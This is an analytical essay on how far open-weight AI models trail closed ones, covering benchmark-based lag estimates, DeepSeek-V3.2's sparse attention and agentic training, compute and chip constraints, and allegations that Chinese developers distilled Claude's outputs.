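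By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rated it on a version of Epoch AI's index built from security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160, just below GPT-5.5 from April at 162, and that the newest closed models scored 171. They warned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

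In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues described GLM-5.3 as having strong abilities like those of Mythos Preview, which had been announced five months earlier. Anthropic sells competing closed models. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview.

### Does the gap close faster each time?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggests how the gap can widen while the lag shrinks. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic work. Each era begins when a closed laboratory introduces a new kind of model, and the gap jumps. Others then work out how the model was made and catch up in about half the time it took in the previous era.

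Catch-up time was measured with a different set of four benchmarks for each era. In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model, from o1-preview in September 2024 to the updated R1 in May 2025. In the agentic era, they took 4.8 months, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

The halving is fragile because three eras provide only two comparisons, and the second depends on which models mark the start and end of the catch-up period. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the chosen agentic tests, but Cloutier and colleagues started with Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use. Starting with GPT-5.2 gives a catch-up time of six months. The reasoning figure is even less certain, because the original R1 had already passed o1-preview on the ECI after 4.3 months. If that counts as catching up, open models took slightly longer to catch up in the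 agentic era than in the reasoning era, and the acceleration disappears.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues picked theirs partly by "personal taste", and they acknowledge that developers can train on close imitations of public tests. Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their agentic tests, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

The idea that the gap moves in cycles is better supported than the halving, and it fits DeepSeek's claim well. DeepSeek published the claim a week after the release of Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the agentic era.

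Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also sees open-weight models catching up. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that they lag closed models by about 4.4 months, based on its own simplified fit to METR's task-length data. In that fit, task length doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

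That forecast deserves little weight, given how few recent open-weight models METR had tested by the spring. In METR's testing, Kimi K2 Thinking did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model more than eight months older. Mozilla also has an interest in the answer, since it has always promoted open software and argues for open AI in its report. Still, the report includes results that favour closed models. On a test of professional knowledge work, Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

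### Why the estimates disagree

The same model's measured lag behind closed models can differ by months depending on whether the tests are public or private. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but was eight months behind on CAISI's, which included non-public tests.

Differences between subjects are less consistent. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch found the reverse, with a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, while *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports a general lag of four months. Those two figures are from October and May, so the difference between them may reflect timing as much as subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.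 Epoch gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, and the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks.

AISI has no published estimate for autumn 2025, when DeepSeek saw the gap widening. Its older figure covers models released up to September 2025, and its newer one covers models from April and June 2026. The WeirdML curve does cover autumn 2025, but it ends before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out.

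Some of the estimates also describe a single model, while others follow the best open-weight model at each date. In AISI's long simulation, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the closed frontier even when new. GLM-5.2, released less than two months after V4 Pro, reached step 11 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 a month later.

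## Why open-weight models trail: the report's three causes tested

The DeepSeek-V3.2 report attributes the gap to three weaknesses: open-weight models process long texts inefficiently, their developers use too little compute for post-training, and the models generalise poorly as agents. DeepSeek built a remedy for each into V3.2, so its experiments give some evidence on whether the diagnosis is right.

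### Inefficient attention

Attention lets a language model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. In its standard form, the model compares each token with every token before it. A text of L tokens takes about L²/2 comparisons (O(L²), ignoring constant factors), so doubling the length quadruples the work. Long texts are common in agentic tasks, where the record of tool calls keeps growing, and in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many long attempts.

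In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Liu and colleagues describe a cheaper form, sparse attention. A small component, the indexer, first scores every earlier token s for its relevance to the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ_j w_tj × ReLU(q_tj · x_s)

The vectors q and x are lists of numbers that the model computes from the current token and an earlier one, respectively, and their product is large when the two tokens match well. ReLU replaces negative products with zero. The indexer makes several such comparisons in parallel, numbered j, and adds up the results, weighted by w. Full attention then runs only on the k tokens with the highest scores, which cuts its work from O(L²) to O(Lk).

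V3.2 uses k = 2,048, so the last token in a text of 128K (131,072) tokens attends to 1/64 as many positions as before. Over the whole text, the number of positions attended to falls about 32-fold, because early tokens have few predecessors anyway. The indexer still compares each token with every earlier one, so its work grows with L², but these comparisons take much less compute.

DeepSeek added this mechanism to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, and gave the resulting model, V3.2-Exp, the same post-training. The two models scored about the same on DeepSeek's benchmarks and in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. On AA-LCR, an independent test with long texts, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher.

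Sparse attention saved computation without a marked loss of ability. This is good evidence that full attention makes open-weight models require more computation, but not that it makes them less capable. If full attention had directly limited their ability, replacing it should have raised scores broadly. Full attention could still do harm indirectly, by leaving less computing power for reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek did not test this. DeepSeek also gives no information about the attention mechanisms of closed models.

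There is better evidence that limited text length hurts performance. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, more than 20% of cases exceeded V3.2's limit of 128K tokens, and the model scored 51.4. When DeepSeek deleted old tool calls each time the context window was 80% full, the score rose to 67.6. Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for a longer limit, but V3.2 kept its predecessor's limit.

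### Too little post-training

In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question. A program scores them, or another model does if there is no clear right answer. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. For example, if two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25.

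DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the pre-training cost on this stage. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3, the ancestor of V3.2, at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.5 million. A tenth of that is roughly $550,000, which is small for a company competing with OpenAI and Google, although the actual share could be well above 10%.

Liu and colleagues write that performance kept improving as they extended the training, and they expect further gains from a larger budget. They don't publish a curve of scores against spending or a closed-model budget for comparison, so their claim that open-weight developers spend too little rests on the gains they saw at DeepSeek. Money may not have been the only obstacle, since much of their method section is about keeping long training runs stable, for example by ignoring bad answers that the current version of the model is now unlikely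 to write.

The best evidence for this cause comes from closed models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article by Anthropic's chief science officer, lists these values alongside scores on a capability index:

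| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15 points higher, so nearly all of the gain must have come after pre-training. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either reasoning model but scored below both. V3.2 trailed by only 7 points on Epoch's index, where o1 and o3 have similar scores. A difference in post-training could easily explain that gap.

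The timing also fits. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the leading laboratories' focus on reinforcement learning. But open-weight developers had reasoning models from January 2025, so post-training can explain the later widening only if closed laboratories increased theirs faster. That's plausible, but nobody has published the budgets that would show it.

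### Weak generalisation in agents

DeepSeek's third remedy was to train on a much wider range of agentic tasks. It used about 85,000 tasks, mostly web searches (50,275) and software repairs (24,667). The new part was 4,417 general tasks in 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own database and tools.

The agent that wrote these tasks added tools whenever a harder version needed them. Its solutions could reach the database only through the tools, so a model had no shortcut to learn.

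Reinforcement learning needs tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. In the trip-planning task, suppose a city has 20 hotels, 30 attractions and 50 restaurants. There are then about 1.5 million ways to plan a day with one hotel, one attraction and two different restaurants. Finding a plan that fits the budget and avoids repeats on other days takes many searches, but the checking program only has to look up a few prices, ratings and names.

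DeepSeek tested whether the skills carried over to new environments. It took a version of V3.2 that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it only on the general tasks, with reasoning switched off. Scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments were not in the training data: τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning for agents covered only search and code, showed no such improvement.

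This is the report's most convincing experiment about causes because it shows that training on varied tools improves performance on unfamiliar ones. The comparison with V3.2-Exp is less controlled, since that model differs in more than its agentic tasks. A cleaner test would have trained the same early version on search and code alone, for the same number of steps.

Reasoning during tool use also helped. R1 discarded its reasoning when a new message arrived, so an agent had to work through the whole problem again after each tool call. V3.2 keeps its reasoning until the user writes again. It scored 38.0 on MCP-Mark with reasoning on and 26.5 with it off, and 35.2 versus 25.6 on Tool-Decathlon. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was only one point.

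None of this shows how closed laboratories train their agents. They may have more realistic training tasks because they have more users. Liu and colleagues took their prompts from the internet or had models write them, and used none from user interactions. The second and third causes also overlap, because agentic training is a kind of post-training. More efficient attention reduces the compute that both need.

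### Computing power and algorithms

V3.2 was also trained with less total computation than the leading closed models. DeepSeek acknowledges this cause but doesn't include it in its list of three. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for V3.2 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 16 times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

More computation doesn't reliably mean a better model, however, as Epoch's own table shows:

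| Model | Release | Training operations (× 10²⁴) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

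If the estimates are roughly right, V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the computation. It also beat the May version of R1 by more than four points with almost the same amount of computation.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of GPT-5's computation would need about a year and a half to match it, but an open-weight model passed GPT-5 after eight months. Either the estimate of GPT-5's computation is too high, or trailing developers improve faster than the field as a whole, perhaps because they can copy methods that already work.

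*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for the second explanation. A 60-fold yearly gain would close a 16-fold gap in about eight months, which is a suspiciously good fit. One commenter objected that the estimate depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. Such models are easy to match with much less computation, so including them inflates the estimated rate.

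Kaplan likewise writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning, and a reply notes that the largest Claude models may have used more. Kaplan's statement makes the difference in computation less important, but a model just under that limit would still have used up to 24 times as much as V3.2.

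The two causes are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs, so the same idea can be worth more to a richer laboratory. Finding such ideas takes experiments that use computing power, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

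Data may be another cause, though the report doesn't list it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs were about 400,000 times smaller than V3.2's training, and anyone could download the datasets, so the experiment can't show how much closed laboratories gain from private data. But it is a good reason to doubt that the report's list of causes is complete.

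Pre-training may also have become a larger part of the problem since DeepSeek made its claim. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that pre-training loss fell about seven times faster from February 2026 onward than it had before. This acceleration came too late to explain the gap of autumn 2025, and none of DeepSeek's three remedies addresses it directly.

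### Chips and the choice to keep models closed

American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and probably account for some of the difference in computation. Liu and colleagues calculated V3.2's running costs on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made to comply with earlier American rules on exports to China.

A shortage of chips can't explain the whole gap between open-weight and closed models. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. According to Epoch AI, training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as the Chinese open-weight models, and it scored 140.8, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. OpenAI had the chips and methods to make a better open-weight model, but presumably preferred to sell access to its best model.

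Closed Chinese models trailed too. By a speculative estimate, Alibaba used more than three times as much computation on its closed Qwen3-Max as DeepSeek used on V3.2. Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 in September 2025, lower than V3.2 did that December, although its score has an unusually wide margin of error. So part of the apparent gap between open-weight and closed models is a gap between American laboratories and everyone else.

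### Distillation

Distillation, by contrast, shortens the lag by letting a follower train on a stronger model's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

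DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, but even a small number can be useful. It had nearly twice as many exchanges as there were agentic tasks in V3.2's training, and Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not date the traffic, so it may have had nothing to do with V3.2.

In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who saw no evidence for this, and some who pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

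American agencies had already named six Chinese companies in an advisory that month. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Anthropic wrote that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gave no figure. The company sells a competing product and uses the accusation to argue for export controls. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. To measure that role, someone would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results, because counting exchanges isn't enough.

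### Perpetual catch-up

*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) combines several of these causes. Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thought in February 2026 that the gap was holding steady at about six months. Closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and open-weight models then catch up on well-known tests. Lambert attributes much of the catching up to distillation, but expects distillation to matter less as models learn more from their own attempts in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's allegations suggest that this shift may be only partial, since a stronger model can also write the tasks and grade the attempts.

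Lambert was surprised by how little the American companies gained from having far more computing power, data and users. One explanation Lambert offers is that performance rises with the logarithm of computation. In that case, a 16-fold advantage in computation would produce the same score gap whether the budgets were small or large, and the gap would widen only if the advantage grew.

That is a problem for any explanation of DeepSeek's claim based on a constant disadvantage. Post-training fits better, because its importance grew quickly in 2025. In mid-2026, though, Lambert still saw no growing gap, "especially in the second half of 2025" (4o4-ai's *my bets on open models mid 2026*). Epoch's index does show the gap widening in those months, so there is conflicting evidence about the trend that post-training is meant to explain.

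Later open-weight models have adopted a version of at least one remedy. Tunguz notes that Moonshot used a new attention design, KDA, in its Kimi models, and DeepSeek reported large gains on agentic tasks for V4.1-Flash. A smaller gap for such models would not prove DeepSeek right about the causes, because developers change a model's size, data and training together.

V3.2 is a useful check because it had all three remedies from the start. On Epoch's index, it scored less than a point above Kimi K2 Thinking, released a month earlier, but on MCP-Mark it scored almost twice as high. The remedies probably improved tool use far more than general ability.
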